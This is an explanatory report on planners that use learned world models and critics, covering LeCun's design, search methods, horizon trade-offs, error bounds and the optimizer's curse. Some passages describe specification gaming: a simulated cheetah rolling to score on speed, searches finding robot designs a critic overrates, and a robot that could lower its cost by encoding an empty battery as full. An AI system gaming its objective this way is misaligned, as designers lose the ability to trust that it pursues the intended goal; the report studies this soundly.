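# Planning against a learned critic: the objective a designer writes and the objective the planner pursues

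## What is a planner with a learned critic?

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by first predicting where it would lead. A planning program considers many possible sequences of actions, called *plans*. It predicts the outcome of each plan, gives that outcome a numerical score, and acts on the plan with the best score. The *planner* is the search procedure that proposes plans and keeps those with the best scores.

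In chess, a planner can use the rules to predict the result of each move exactly. A robot arm or a self-driving car has no such rules, so engineers train a neural network, called a *world model*, to predict the next state from the current state and action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines the term as a compressed model of how physical states change, built with finite computing resources. By that definition, every world model is an approximation. Its predictions also become unreliable after some number of steps, but the consequences of an action continue beyond that point. Many planners therefore contain a second learned network, the *critic*, which takes a situation as input and estimates the costs or rewards still to come.

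### The parts

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a general design for machines of this kind in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It is a position paper without experiments, and LeCun says most of its ideas are old ones from control theory, robotics, neuroscience and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards or costs). The paper is a useful example because LeCun clearly marks which parts the designer fixes and which parts change with learning.

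A perception module turns sensor readings into a *latent state*, a vector of learned features that represents the current situation. The world model takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. The actor, the planner in this design, proposes action sequences and improves them. A short-term memory stores states with their costs. The cost module outputs one number, which LeCun calls energy and explains as the agent's "discomfort". The actor looks for plans that keep this number low.

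The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The designer writes the intrinsic cost, or *written cost*, and LeCun makes it immutable so that learning cannot shift the agent's basic drives. For a robot, it might be high when an outside force overloads a joint, when the surroundings are dangerously hot or when the battery runs low, and low when a legged machine is standing up. It rates one state at a time and contains no forecast. The critic learns to predict the future intrinsic cost. LeCun uses it to anticipate long-term outcomes with little use of the world model, which takes a lot of computation, and to let the system focus on a subgoal through a learned cost.

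Both halves consist of several terms, and the module computes a weighted sum of them all. A sixth module, the configurator, sets the weights to suit the task. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

### One round of planning

Suppose a legged robot has a low battery and the charging point is across the room. Perception encodes the scene as a latent state, and the actor proposes a sequence of twenty movements. The world model predicts the state after the first movement, then uses each prediction as the input for the next until it reaches the twentieth. The number of simulated steps is the *horizon*. The cost module then rates the predicted states. A predicted fall raises the intrinsic cost, and the critic adds an estimate of the cost that will follow. The actor changes the plan to lower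 the total, and the simulation runs again, as many times as needed. The robot then carries out only the first movement or the first few. The memory records the states and costs, and the process starts again from a new observation.

Control engineers have long called this procedure model-predictive control. LeCun also describes it that way, with one difference from the classical version, which is that the world model and the cost function are learned. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the constant replanning crucial because it lets the controller correct its planning errors with real observations. But replanning corrects for a robot's slips more reliably than for the critic's errors. If the robot slips, the next observation shows its real position, and the next plan starts from there. If the critic overrates standing in a certain corner of the room, the next observation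 may not reveal the error, and the same critic rates the new plan.

LeCun also describes a faster mode, in which a network called a policy maps the state to an action without simulation. The system can train this policy to imitate the results of its own planning, then use the policy's output as the starting point for the next plan.

LeCun's actor minimizes a cost, while most work in reinforcement learning maximizes a reward or a value. The two differ only by a minus sign. This report calls the number that the planner maximizes the *score*, and costs enter it with a minus sign. A plan with an estimated total cost of 7 has a score of −7, which is better than the −9 of a plan with an estimated total cost of 9.

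### How the search finds a good plan

LeCun leaves the choice of search method open. Three families are in wide use.

The cross-entropy method needs only the scores. Reuven Rubinstein devised it in the 1990s to estimate the probability of rare events. *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues, 2020) describes how planners use it. A plan for a robot with seven motors and a horizon of thirty steps is a list of 210 numbers. The planner draws a few hundred such lists at random, each number from its own bell curve, then simulates every plan and sorts the plans by score. It keeps a small set at the top, the "elites", and refits the bell curves to their average and spread. Then it samples again. After several rounds the curves have narrowed around plans with high scores. At the next time step the planner shifts the final averages along by one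 position and starts from there. Most of the sampled plans are discarded. Pinneri and colleagues estimate that, with the settings of one well-known earlier system, the planner samples about 55,000 actions for every action the robot takes.

Gradient planning requires the world model and the critic to be neural networks, so that the planner can use calculus to find, for every action in the plan, the direction in which a small change would raise the score. The planner takes a small step in that direction and repeats. This is similar to training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the actions change. Gradient planning needs far fewer simulations than sampling, but it can get stuck on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) starts from five candidate plans that a policy suggests and improves each one by gradient. It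 evaluates the world model 15 times per decision, compared with 9,216 times for the sampling planner it replaces in TD-MPC2, a widely used system.

Tree search suits problems with separate moves, such as board games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero, which builds a tree whose branches are possible moves. Each simulation follows a path down from the current position, favouring moves that have done well or that it has rarely tried. At the end of the path, it adds a new position, uses the critic to estimate its value, and averages that estimate into the value of every position along the path. MuZero then favours the moves that the simulations visited most. It ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

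Numbers like these are the planner's *search budget*, which is how many plans, or rounds of improvement, it may try. All three methods use only the critic's score to guide the search, so none of them can distinguish a plan that deserves its high score from one that the critic overrates.

### Why use a critic at all?

If the designer cares about the written cost, the planner could in principle simulate to the end of the task and add up the written costs. One obstacle is the amount of computation this requires. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that had to push a cube. Planning in real time with 128 parallel simulations took at least 16 Nvidia H200 processors, even after the researchers cut the computation per prediction and limited the cross-entropy method to a single round of refinement.

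The other obstacle is that errors accumulate, because each prediction is the input for the next. Suppose a world model goes badly wrong on one step in fifty. The chance of at least one bad step is about 6 percent over three steps and 45 percent over thirty, and every prediction after a bad step describes a situation that will not occur. According to *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026), the cross-entropy method reliably finds near-optimal plans while the horizon stays within an accuracy window, but longer plans become unreliable. So designers keep horizons short. TD-MPC2, for example, looks three steps ahead. But a planner that ignored everything after the third step would never walk towards a charging point across the room. Spieler and Behnke note that most leading methods therefore learn a value function to estimate what lies beyond the horizon.

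A planner can also work without a critic by measuring how close the last predicted state comes to a goal. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a system that follows LeCun's approach to world models, controls a robot arm this way. It receives a picture of the desired result and uses the cross-entropy method to find actions whose predicted latent state is nearest to the picture's latent state. However, a state whose features are close to the goal's may still take many steps to reach. Sommer and Schilling (2026) tested this in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* with two rooms joined by a door, where a spot just behind the wall looks close but takes a long detour to reach. With one of their two world models and the goal 100 steps away, the cross-entropy method succeeded in 13 percent of trials using feature distance and 73 percent using a learned critic.

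In a second task, however, with a two-jointed arm and no walls to get around, the same planner did worse with the critic (88 percent) than without it (99 percent). A critic helps when it carries information that simple distance lacks, but it also adds errors of its own. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches by training the features so that the distance between them approximates a critic's estimate.

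### How a critic learns, and where it can be trusted

When Meta AI published a summary of LeCun's design in February 2022, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, it listed the precise training of the critic among the things still to be defined. The full paper, four months later, sketches a method. While the agent operates, the memory stores triplets: a time τ, the state $s_\tau$ at that time, and the intrinsic cost of that state. For training, the system retrieves an old state together with the intrinsic cost from some moment δ later, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference

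$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2,$$

where IC is the intrinsic cost and TC, for "trainable cost", is the critic's output. In the case of the robot, the critic receives many records of the form "in this position, and a minute later the battery was empty" and comes to output a high cost for such positions. LeCun presents this as the simple case and mentions richer targets, such as a sum of all future costs in which later ones count for less.

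MuZero uses a target of that richer kind. In Atari games, it adds up the rewards of the next several steps, then adds its search's estimate of the value of the state that follows. This method, called bootstrapping, lets the critic learn before the game ends, but it also means that the critic learns partly from earlier estimates, so a mistake in one state's value can spread to the states that lead to it. In LeCun's version, mistakes can also come from the world model, because the memory may hold imagined states as well as perceived ones. If the world model wrongly predicts that a move is harmless, that prediction can enter the critic's training data.

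A critic trained this way has learned what tended to follow the recorded states, given how the system behaved at the time. Its estimates are often good for states that resemble those, but it also outputs a number for states unlike any of them, where no data has corrected its estimates.

A critic's false estimate can persist when a planner gathers the data, because the planner may never act on it. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy example in which the critic overrates one of two end points. An agent that starts on the left looks one step ahead, sees the better reward and always goes to the good end point. It never visits the overrated one, so the false estimate stays. An agent that starts on the right then heads for the wrong end point. An agent with no lookahead would have gone straight to the overrated end point, received less reward than predicted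 and corrected the estimate.

The same team compared the critic of TD-MPC2 with the returns its policy achieved. For a simulated hopper with four controls, the critic was 15 percent too optimistic. For a simulated humanoid learning to run with 61 controls, it was 2,159 percent too optimistic. A critic in a leading system can therefore be wrong by a factor of more than twenty, and training did not steadily remove the error. These figures are averages over starting states under the policy, not the planner, so they do not measure how much worse the robot's chosen plans were.

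### Critic errors and world-model errors

A driver planning a trip to the office expects a left turn to lead onto the ring road, but roadworks have closed the slip road and the car ends up in a side street. This is a world-model error, a false belief about where an action leads. The next week the slip road is open, and the driver reaches the ring road as predicted. The driver expects the rest of the trip to take ten minutes, because every earlier trip on the ring road was on a Sunday, but today is Monday and it takes forty. This is a critic error, because the driver predicted the state correctly but misjudged what would follow from it.

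Both kinds turn up in robots. Sommer and Schilling examined the failures of a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube, and found that one world model predicted the cube would attach to the gripper even when the grasp had missed. A perfect critic would have rated such a plan highly, because the predicted state, with the cube in the gripper, is a good one. Bohlinger and Peters (2026) report the opposite case in *Shape Your Body*. They searched over robot designs instead of action plans, adjusting masses, joints and motors to raise a critic's estimate, with no world model involved. When they put no limits on the search, it often found designs for which the critic predicted high returns but real performance collapsed.

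One can tell a world model error from a critic error by carrying out a plan as far as the horizon. If the robot ends up somewhere other than predicted, the world model erred. If it ends up in the predicted state but the later costs differ from the critic's estimate, the critic erred. Lin and colleagues bound how far a planner can fall short of the best possible behaviour, with a separate term for each error. The critic's term shrinks as the horizon grows.

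The written cost itself can also be flawed. Pinneri and colleagues wanted a simulated two-legged "cheetah" to run, and its objective rewarded forward speed. Strong search methods often make it roll instead, so the researchers added a heavy penalty for tipping over. Better learning would not have fixed the mismatch between the original objective and what the designers wanted, because the simulator's own physics supplied the predictions and rolling does score well on forward speed.

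Even if the written cost is faultless, the planner may not choose the best plan by that cost. The *true value* of a plan is how well it does by the written cost when the system carries it out. The planner has no access to true values, so it scores plans using predicted states and the critic's estimates, and acts on the plan with the best score. When the critic and the world model are accurate, that plan also has the best true value, or close to it. When they are not, a plan can get the best score because one of them errs in its favour, which researchers call *exploitation*. The search therefore optimizes a partly learned function rather than the one the designer wrote. Which of the two, if either, is the system's objective?

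## How much of a plan's score does the written cost decide?

The written cost is part of both the designer's function and the function the planner optimizes. The planner's function also includes learned parts, and their influence depends largely on the horizon.

### The score, term by term

For a plan of $H$ actions, $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{H-1}$, a standard score is

$$S = -\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1}\, c(\hat z_t) + \gamma^{H}\, \hat V(\hat z_H)\right].$$

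The written cost $c$ rates each of the $H$ predicted states, and the critic $\hat V$ estimates all the cost that comes after the last one. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1 that makes later costs count for less. At 0.99, each step of delay takes 1 percent off. The predicted states come from

$$\hat z_0 = \hat E(x), \qquad \hat z_t = \hat f(\hat z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the current observation, $\hat E$ is the encoder (the network in the perception module that computes the latent state) and $\hat f$ is the world model.

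A hat marks everything that learning produces. The designer writes $c$ and chooses $\gamma$ and $H$, but the input to $c$ also has a hat, because it is a state predicted by two learned networks rather than measured by a sensor. If the world model wrongly predicts that a robot will stay upright on ice, $c$ gives a low cost to an upright state that will never occur. Computing the plan's true value would require replacing every $\hat z_t$ with the state that actually follows, and the critic's estimate with the costs that actually come afterwards.

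Many planners learn even more of the score. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) points out that systems such as TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, learn the reward for each step as well as the value. The step cost $c$ is then also a learned estimate, $\hat{c}$, and the designer's objective affects the planner only through the training data. Sommer and Schilling's planner has no cost for individual steps and scores a plan only by the critic's estimate at the last predicted state.

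### What the horizon does

Suppose every step costs the same amount, $c$. The total discounted cost over an infinite horizon is $c/(1-\gamma)$. The first $H$ steps account for $c(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$, and the critic has to supply the remaining $\gamma^H c/(1-\gamma)$, which is a fraction $\gamma^H$ of the total.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's share of the total is about 95 percent at a horizon of 5 steps, 61 percent at 50 and 13 percent at 200. The written cost makes up at least half of the total only at horizons of 69 steps or more. A planner that looked three steps ahead, as TD-MPC2 does, would get 97 percent of the total from its critic at this discount. With a discount factor of 0.9, the critic's share falls to 59 percent at 5 steps and half a percent at 50. But then events more than a few dozen steps away have little effect on the total, which makes 0.9 unsuitable if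 the charging point is across the room.

These percentages are shares of each plan's total score, but a planner chooses by the differences between plans. If all the candidate plans end in states that the critic rates equally, the critic doesn't affect the choice, even when it supplies 95 percent of every total. This might happen when one plan makes the robot fall over and the others don't. If the plans have about the same cost along the way but end in different places, the critic's ratings alone determine the choice.

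Still, the share gives a fair idea of how much damage a small error in the critic can do. At a cost of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a correct critic would output 100. If the critic is wrong by 1 percent at the end of one plan, that plan's total shifts by 0.95 at a horizon of 5. To outweigh the error, another plan would have to save almost a full step's written cost over those 5 steps. At a horizon of 200, the same error shifts the total by 0.13, and another plan could save that much over 200 steps.

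Assuming a constant cost overstates how much the written cost decides. In chess, only the final result affects the written cost, so a plan that stops before the end of the game gets its entire score from the critic, whatever the horizon. When a robot must reach a goal, each step often costs the same until it arrives. Two plans of equal length that both fall short then have the same written cost, so their scores can differ only in the critic's part.

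That need not lead to bad choices. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) observes that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, has the same structure as a model-predictive controller: it searches over future moves and uses a trained network to rate the positions at the end. AlphaZero plays far better with this search than when its network picks moves directly. Bertsekas explains that, for planners in general, looking $H$ steps ahead with a critic is equivalent to looking one step ahead with a better critic, one that already accounts for the best choices over the following $H-1$ steps. However, AlphaZero's extra steps add correct information because it has the exact rules of the game, while a learned world model's predictions may be wrong.

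### How much can a wrong critic cost?

There is a classical bound for the case in which the world model is exact. In the lecture slides *Topics in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2022) it takes this form, with the symbols adapted:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon.$$

The loss is the extra discounted cost a system accumulates over the whole future because it keeps replanning with the flawed critic instead of acting perfectly. $\varepsilon$ is the critic's largest error in any state.

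Suppose the planner picks plan A when plan B is best. The critic's estimate enters each plan's total with weight $\gamma^H$, so its error can make A look better than it is by at most $\gamma^H\varepsilon$, and B look worse by at most the same amount. A can therefore cost at most $2\gamma^H\varepsilon$ more than B. The planner can repeat a mistake of that size at every step, and the discounted sum of those mistakes is $2\gamma^H\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

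This argument assumes that the world model is exact, that the planner finds the plan with the best score, and that the discount factor is below 1. Bertsekas states the result for problems with finitely many states. Less obviously, $\varepsilon$ must measure the critic's distance from the lowest cost that any behaviour could achieve from a state. A critic that has learned the costs of the system's past behaviour can predict them perfectly and still have a large $\varepsilon$, because that behaviour was not the best possible.

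The bound is weak at short horizons. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. For a critic whose largest error is 1, the bound at a horizon of 5 steps is 190, which gives no information because it is above that maximum. The bound falls to 27 at 200 steps and drops below 1 only at 528.

Real performance can be much better than this, and Bertsekas calls the bound overly conservative when the critic is close to correct. With finitely many states and actions, if the critic's error is small enough, the planner still ranks the best action first in every state, so the loss is zero even though the bound is positive. Bertsekas also reports that, if there is discounting as well, a long enough lookahead gives the best possible behaviour however wrong the critic is.

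In a small example from the family of problems that Bertsekas uses, a poor critic makes a planner fail, and one more step of lookahead fixes it. The state is a number $x$, the control is $u$, and the next state is $2x + u$, so the state doubles at every step without control. Each step costs $x^2 + u^2$, with no discounting. The lowest achievable total cost from $x$ is about $4.24x^2$. Suppose the critic estimates only $0.9x^2$, less than a quarter of the true value. A planner that looks one step ahead then applies too little control, because the critic underestimates the cost of large values of $x$. The state grows by about 5 percent per step forever, and the total cost is infinite. A second step of lookahead adds one more exact cost term to the score. With the same critic, the state now shrinks by nearly half at each step, and the total cost is about 3 percent above the minimum.

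A bound based on the worst error in any state also counts errors in states the system never comes near. In *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Hansson and Wahlberg (2026) tighten this bound for tasks that end when the system reaches a goal. Their bound weights each mistake by how often the system is expected to visit the state where it occurs. It includes critic errors only at states that can occur one transition after a visited state. They also prove that the factor of two in the uniform version of the bound cannot be improved in general.

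For a system that must reach its goal in as few steps as possible, Hansson and Wahlberg prove that a critic error below half a step in every state guarantees that the system gets there, and that no larger threshold guarantees it. An error of half a step can make a state four steps from the goal look as good as one five steps away, if the critic adds half a step to the first and subtracts half a step from the second. The estimates then give the planner no basis for moving closer. The critic described earlier, whose estimates for a simulated humanoid were too optimistic by a factor of more than twenty, is far less accurate than this.

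With a learned world model, the bound needs more terms. Lin and colleagues use this one:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[C + \frac{\varepsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H \varepsilon\right].$$

$C$ comes from the world model's errors and depends on the horizon, and $\varepsilon_p$ is the gap in score between the plan the search finds and the best-scored plan. The denominator differs from Bertsekas's. It suits a planner that carries out all $H$ actions before replanning, and so chooses only once every $H$ steps.

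The table shows how the critic's influence shrinks and the risk of a bad prediction grows, for a discount factor of 0.99. The last column uses the earlier example of a world model that makes a bad prediction on one step in fifty.

| Horizon | Critic's share at constant cost | Bound on the loss with an exact model | Chance of at least one bad prediction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 97% | 194ε | 6% |
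| 5 | 95% | 190ε | 10% |
| 50 | 61% | 121ε | 64% |
| 200 | 13% | 27ε | 98% |

At 200 steps the written cost supplies most of the score, but with this world model it is almost certainly computed partly on states that will not occur. No row of the table describes a planner that relies mainly on the written cost and also has accurate predictions. To get one, the designer needs a better world model or a shorter task.

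### Counting the same cost twice

The standard score uses the critic once, at the end. LeCun's formulas are different. The cost module rates each state as

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s),$$

the intrinsic cost plus the critic's output, and the planner minimizes the sum of $C$ over every predicted state:

$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t).$$

Taken literally, this adds the critic's forecast of a future cost to the total and then, a step later, adds the cost itself.

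That can change which plan the planner chooses, even when the critic makes no errors. Suppose the critic predicts the next step's intrinsic cost exactly, which is LeCun's simple training target with a delay of one step, and the planner looks three steps ahead. Over the first four steps, plan A has intrinsic costs of 3, 0, 0 and 0, and plan B has 0, 2, 0 and 0.

| | Step 1: IC + TC | Step 2: IC + TC | Step 3: IC + TC | Summed F | Written total |
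|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plan A | 3 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Plan B | 0 + 2 | 2 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 4 | 2 |

Plan B has a lower total written cost than plan A, 2 against 3, but the planner picks A. B's cost of 2 enters the planner's sum twice, once as a forecast from an earlier predicted state and again at the step where it occurs. A's cost of 3 enters only once because it occurs at the first step, and there is no earlier predicted state from which to forecast it.

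The distortion gets worse if the critic learns to predict the sum of all future costs, a target LeCun also mentions. Without discounting, a cost at step 2 then counts twice, a cost at step 3 three times, and so on up to the horizon. This gives later costs more weight, the opposite of discounting. With a horizon of 20, the planner would accept a cost of 19 now to avoid a cost of 1 at step 20.

Using the critic only at the last step removes the problem. Plan A then correctly totals 3 and plan B totals 2. The critic needs the richer target when used this way, because a forecast of one later step leaves out everything beyond it. A planner can also use the critic at every step if it adds the change in the critic's estimate instead of the estimate itself. Hu and Xu score each step this way, as its reward plus the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one. If these terms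 are summed with the ordinary discount, each intermediate estimate is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the standard score apart from a constant that is the same for all plans. Hu and Xu instead discount the later terms more steeply, which gives a weighted average of the standard scores for all horizons up to the full one.

The slip should not count heavily against a position paper. LeCun says only that the total is "generally" a sum over time steps, and an engineer building the system would probably notice the problem and fix it. But the formulas reflect an ambiguity in the text. LeCun first says the agent's overall objective is to stay in states with low average energy, where energy includes the critic's output, and soon afterwards says its ultimate goal is to keep intrinsic cost low over the long run. Plans A and B show that these objectives can conflict even when everything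 learned is correct.

### A fixed cost that reads learned features

So far we have treated $c$ as the part of the score that the designer controls. But even an immutable cost can give different results if its inputs change, and in LeCun's design those inputs are latent states.

The robot can read its current battery level or the force on a joint from a sensor, but for future states the planner has only a predicted vector of features. The designer must therefore write $c$ as a function of those features, which are unlabeled. One solution is to record latent states together with sensor readings and train a small network to recover the battery level from the features, but part of the "written" cost is then learned.

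V-JEPA 2's cost is the distance between the predicted features and the goal's. The designer writes the distance formula, and training determines what counts as near. Sommer and Schilling prove that accurate prediction does not guarantee that this distance is a good cost. Suppose a latent state has two features. Plan A ends 1 unit from the goal along the first feature, and plan B ends 2 units away along the second, so the planner chooses A. If the first feature is multiplied by ten everywhere and the world model is adjusted to match, the model predicts exactly as well as before, because only the units have changed. But A is now 10 units from the goal and B is still 2, so the planner chooses B. Sommer and Schilling's theorem concerns one state and two goals, and they show that the ratio between the two distances can be made as large as one likes. They add that latent distance may still be a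 good cost in a particular system.

The experiments are consistent with this. In the task with two rooms and a door, the same planner and feature-distance formula succeeded in 13 percent of trials with a world model called LeWorldModel and in 52 percent with another, PLDM. The features may not explain the whole gap, because the two models may also differ in how well they predict. With the learned critic, PLDM's success rate was similar, at 49 percent, but LeWorldModel's rose well above that.

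Hu and Xu train a world model without training it to predict states. The latent states it imagines only have to give the right value when the critic evaluates them, so two different situations can share a latent state if they are equally far from the goal. On 17 datasets of simulated movement and manipulation with state inputs, their planner averaged a 63 percent success rate, compared with 33 percent for the strongest comparable method. The model's errors in predicting the next latent state were orders of magnitude larger than those of a model trained for that purpose, and training it to reduce them lowered the planner's success rate. But a designer who wanted to add a written cost for, say, an overheating motor could have trouble, because nothing in this training keeps the motor's temperature in the latent state unless it affects the time to the goal.

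Retraining raises the same problem inside a single system. Suppose $c$ penalizes high values of feature 7, which rises with the strain on the robot's knee. After further training, several other features together encode the strain, and feature 7 mostly tracks the brightness of the room. The code of $c$ hasn't changed, but it now penalizes bright rooms, even though the new encoder and world model may predict better than the old ones. In practice, an update that starts from the old network would more likely shift the features gradually, which would make the change harder to notice. The stored memories also go out of date because they contain latent states from the old encoder. A critic that trains on them learns from vectors that no longer mean what they did.

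A designer could freeze the encoder that $c$ reads, but then the cost would not benefit from better perception, and the robot may meet situations that the old features represent badly. Retraining a small network between the features and the cost would keep the cost's meaning up to date, but it would also make part of the cost learnable again. LeCun's paper does not choose between these options, but it does state that gradients of the total energy can flow back through the perception module for learning as well as for planning. If that learning adjusted the encoder to lower the energy, the robot could reduce its cost by encoding an empty battery as a full one, without any change to the intrinsic cost function.

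## Why are the best-scored plans overestimated on average?

Even if a critic is unbiased, meaning that its errors for any given plan average zero, the plan it scores highest is on average worth less than its score. That plan usually wins partly because it is good and partly because the critic overrates it.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about executives who compare investments using an analyst's estimates of their value. Others had already described similar effects. In 1974, K. C. Brown wrote about an apparent bias in revenue estimates for investment projects, and in 1984, J. Richard Harrison and James March wrote about surprises after decisions.

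### The proof

Suppose a planner compares $n$ plans with true values $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$. The scores are unbiased, so the average of $S_i$ over the critic's random errors is $v_i$. Let $k$ be the plan with the highest score, which the planner chooses, and let $b$ be the plan with the highest true value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes one line:

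$$S_k - v_k \;\ge\; S_b - v_k \;\ge\; S_b - v_b.$$

The first inequality holds because plan $k$ has the highest score, and the second because plan $b$ has the highest true value. The last expression is the critic's error on plan $b$, which averages zero because the errors don't affect which plan is $b$. The overestimate of the chosen plan, on the left, therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero unless plan $b$ always gets the top score. The average can be above zero for plan $k$ because the errors help determine which plan is $k$.

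The middle expression gives a stronger result. On average, $S_b - v_k$ equals $v_b - v_k$, the value lost by choosing plan $k$ instead of $b$. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) state this result in *SAFER* for a self-driving planner that simulates 1.6 seconds ahead and uses a critic to estimate the value after that. If the model is unbiased, then on average the planner overestimates its chosen plan by at least as much as it loses by not choosing the best one. They also prove that the loss in any one decision is at most the error on the chosen plan minus the error on the best plan. So the critic can be badly wrong about all the other plans without adding to the loss, as long as the planner doesn't choose any of them.

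### Three options worth nothing

In Smith and Winkler's first example, three options all have a true value of zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who trusts it will be disappointed by that much on average. The average rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. Choosing the highest estimate loses no value here, because every option is equally good.

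They then spaced the true values evenly, at $-\Delta$, $0$ and $\Delta$. A simulation error made the disappointments in the original article too small for this case, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. When $\Delta$ is 1, the best option is chosen 73 percent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported. When $\Delta$ is 2, the best option is chosen 92 percent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.21.

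The overestimate of 0.54 has two parts. The winning estimate averages about 1.22, which is 0.22 above the best option's value of 1. The winning option is worth only 0.68 on average, because it is sometimes not the best one, and this shortfall of 0.32 is the only part that is a real loss.

Smith and Winkler also show that shared errors weaken the effect. Suppose two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the larger estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average error is zero. A planner's errors can be shared in this way when the critic overrates the robot's surroundings as a whole. This adds about the same amount to every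 plan's score, so the planner still chooses the same plan.

A gap between predicted and actual returns is therefore not enough to measure the curse. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the predicted return of each plan that a simulated robot carried out with the return it then received. At a horizon of 10 steps, the predictions were 2.05 to 2.19 too high for every planner tested, whether it used gradients or sampling. The paper attributes this overestimation to the critic's having been deliberately trained to predict above the average return. To isolate the effect of selection, one would have to run the same comparison on randomly chosen plans and see how much smaller the gap was.

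A critic can also be too pessimistic overall. When Spieler and Behnke tested TD-MPC2's critic on a simulated running dog controlled by a much stronger policy, the critic underestimated the returns. A planner using such a critic still tends to choose the plans it underestimates least, but the chosen plan's score may be below its true value.

### Does a wider search make things worse?

The true values were fixed in the examples so far, but a planner that samples plans at random also finds better plans as it tries more of them. Suppose the plans' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the critic adds an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41.

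The average maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 for ten draws. For larger numbers, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation $(0.2069 \ln(\ln n) + 0.942)^4$, which is 3.24 for a thousand draws. Multiplying the average maximum by 1.41 gives the average score of the chosen plan. The plan's true value is on average half its score, because true values and errors have the same spread and so contribute equally to a high score.

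| Plans considered | Score of the chosen plan | True value of the chosen plan | Highest true value among the plans |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Going from ten plans to a thousand raises both the average disappointment and the true value of the chosen plan from about 1.1 to 2.3. The robot therefore behaves better with the larger search, even though the forecast is worse. With a thousand plans, the score is 2.29 too high, but the chosen plan is worth only 0.95 less than the one a planner with a perfect critic would choose.

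In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) argues that, for decisions in general, the optimizer may well be choosing correctly, and the mistake is to take the winning estimate at face value. People who cite the curse as a danger of optimization often miss this. A company that budgets for the winning estimate will run short of money, even if it picked the right project. For a robot that only needs to act, an inflated score may do no harm.

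In the table, the chosen plan always achieves 71 percent of the highest true value, and the correlation between scores and true values is also 0.71. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove a related result for planners that take a weighted average of many sampled plans. In one version, a plan's weight rises in proportion to its score. If the search is gentle enough that every plan keeps some weight, the true gain from searching equals the correlation times the spread of the true values times a measure of how unequal the weights are. Such a search therefore helps on average if the correlation is positive. The correlation has to hold among the plans the planner considers, and a critic that does well on its training data may do worse on those plans.

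The table also assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread for every plan. But a neural critic makes similar errors on similar plans, so a thousand small variations of one plan inflate the top score less than a thousand unrelated plans would. Heavy-tailed errors, or large errors concentrated in a few plans, can reverse the conclusion and make more search harmful.

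### Correcting the score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence about a plan's value and combine it with what one knew beforehand. Suppose plans of a certain kind have true values that follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma_v^2$, and that the critic's error has mean zero and variance $\sigma_e^2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true value $v$, given a score $S$, is proportional to the prior probability of $v$ times the probability of an error of $S - v$:

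$$p(v \mid S) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(v-m)^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(S-v)^2}{2\sigma_e^2}\right).$$

The product is another bell curve, so its average is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives $(v-m)/\sigma_v^2 = (S-v)/\sigma_e^2$, and solving for $v$ gives the corrected score:

$$\hat v = m + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(S-m).$$

The formula moves every score towards the prior mean, and moves it further when the critic is noisier. In the planning example, the fraction is one half, so a score of 4.6 becomes 2.3, which is the plan's average true value.

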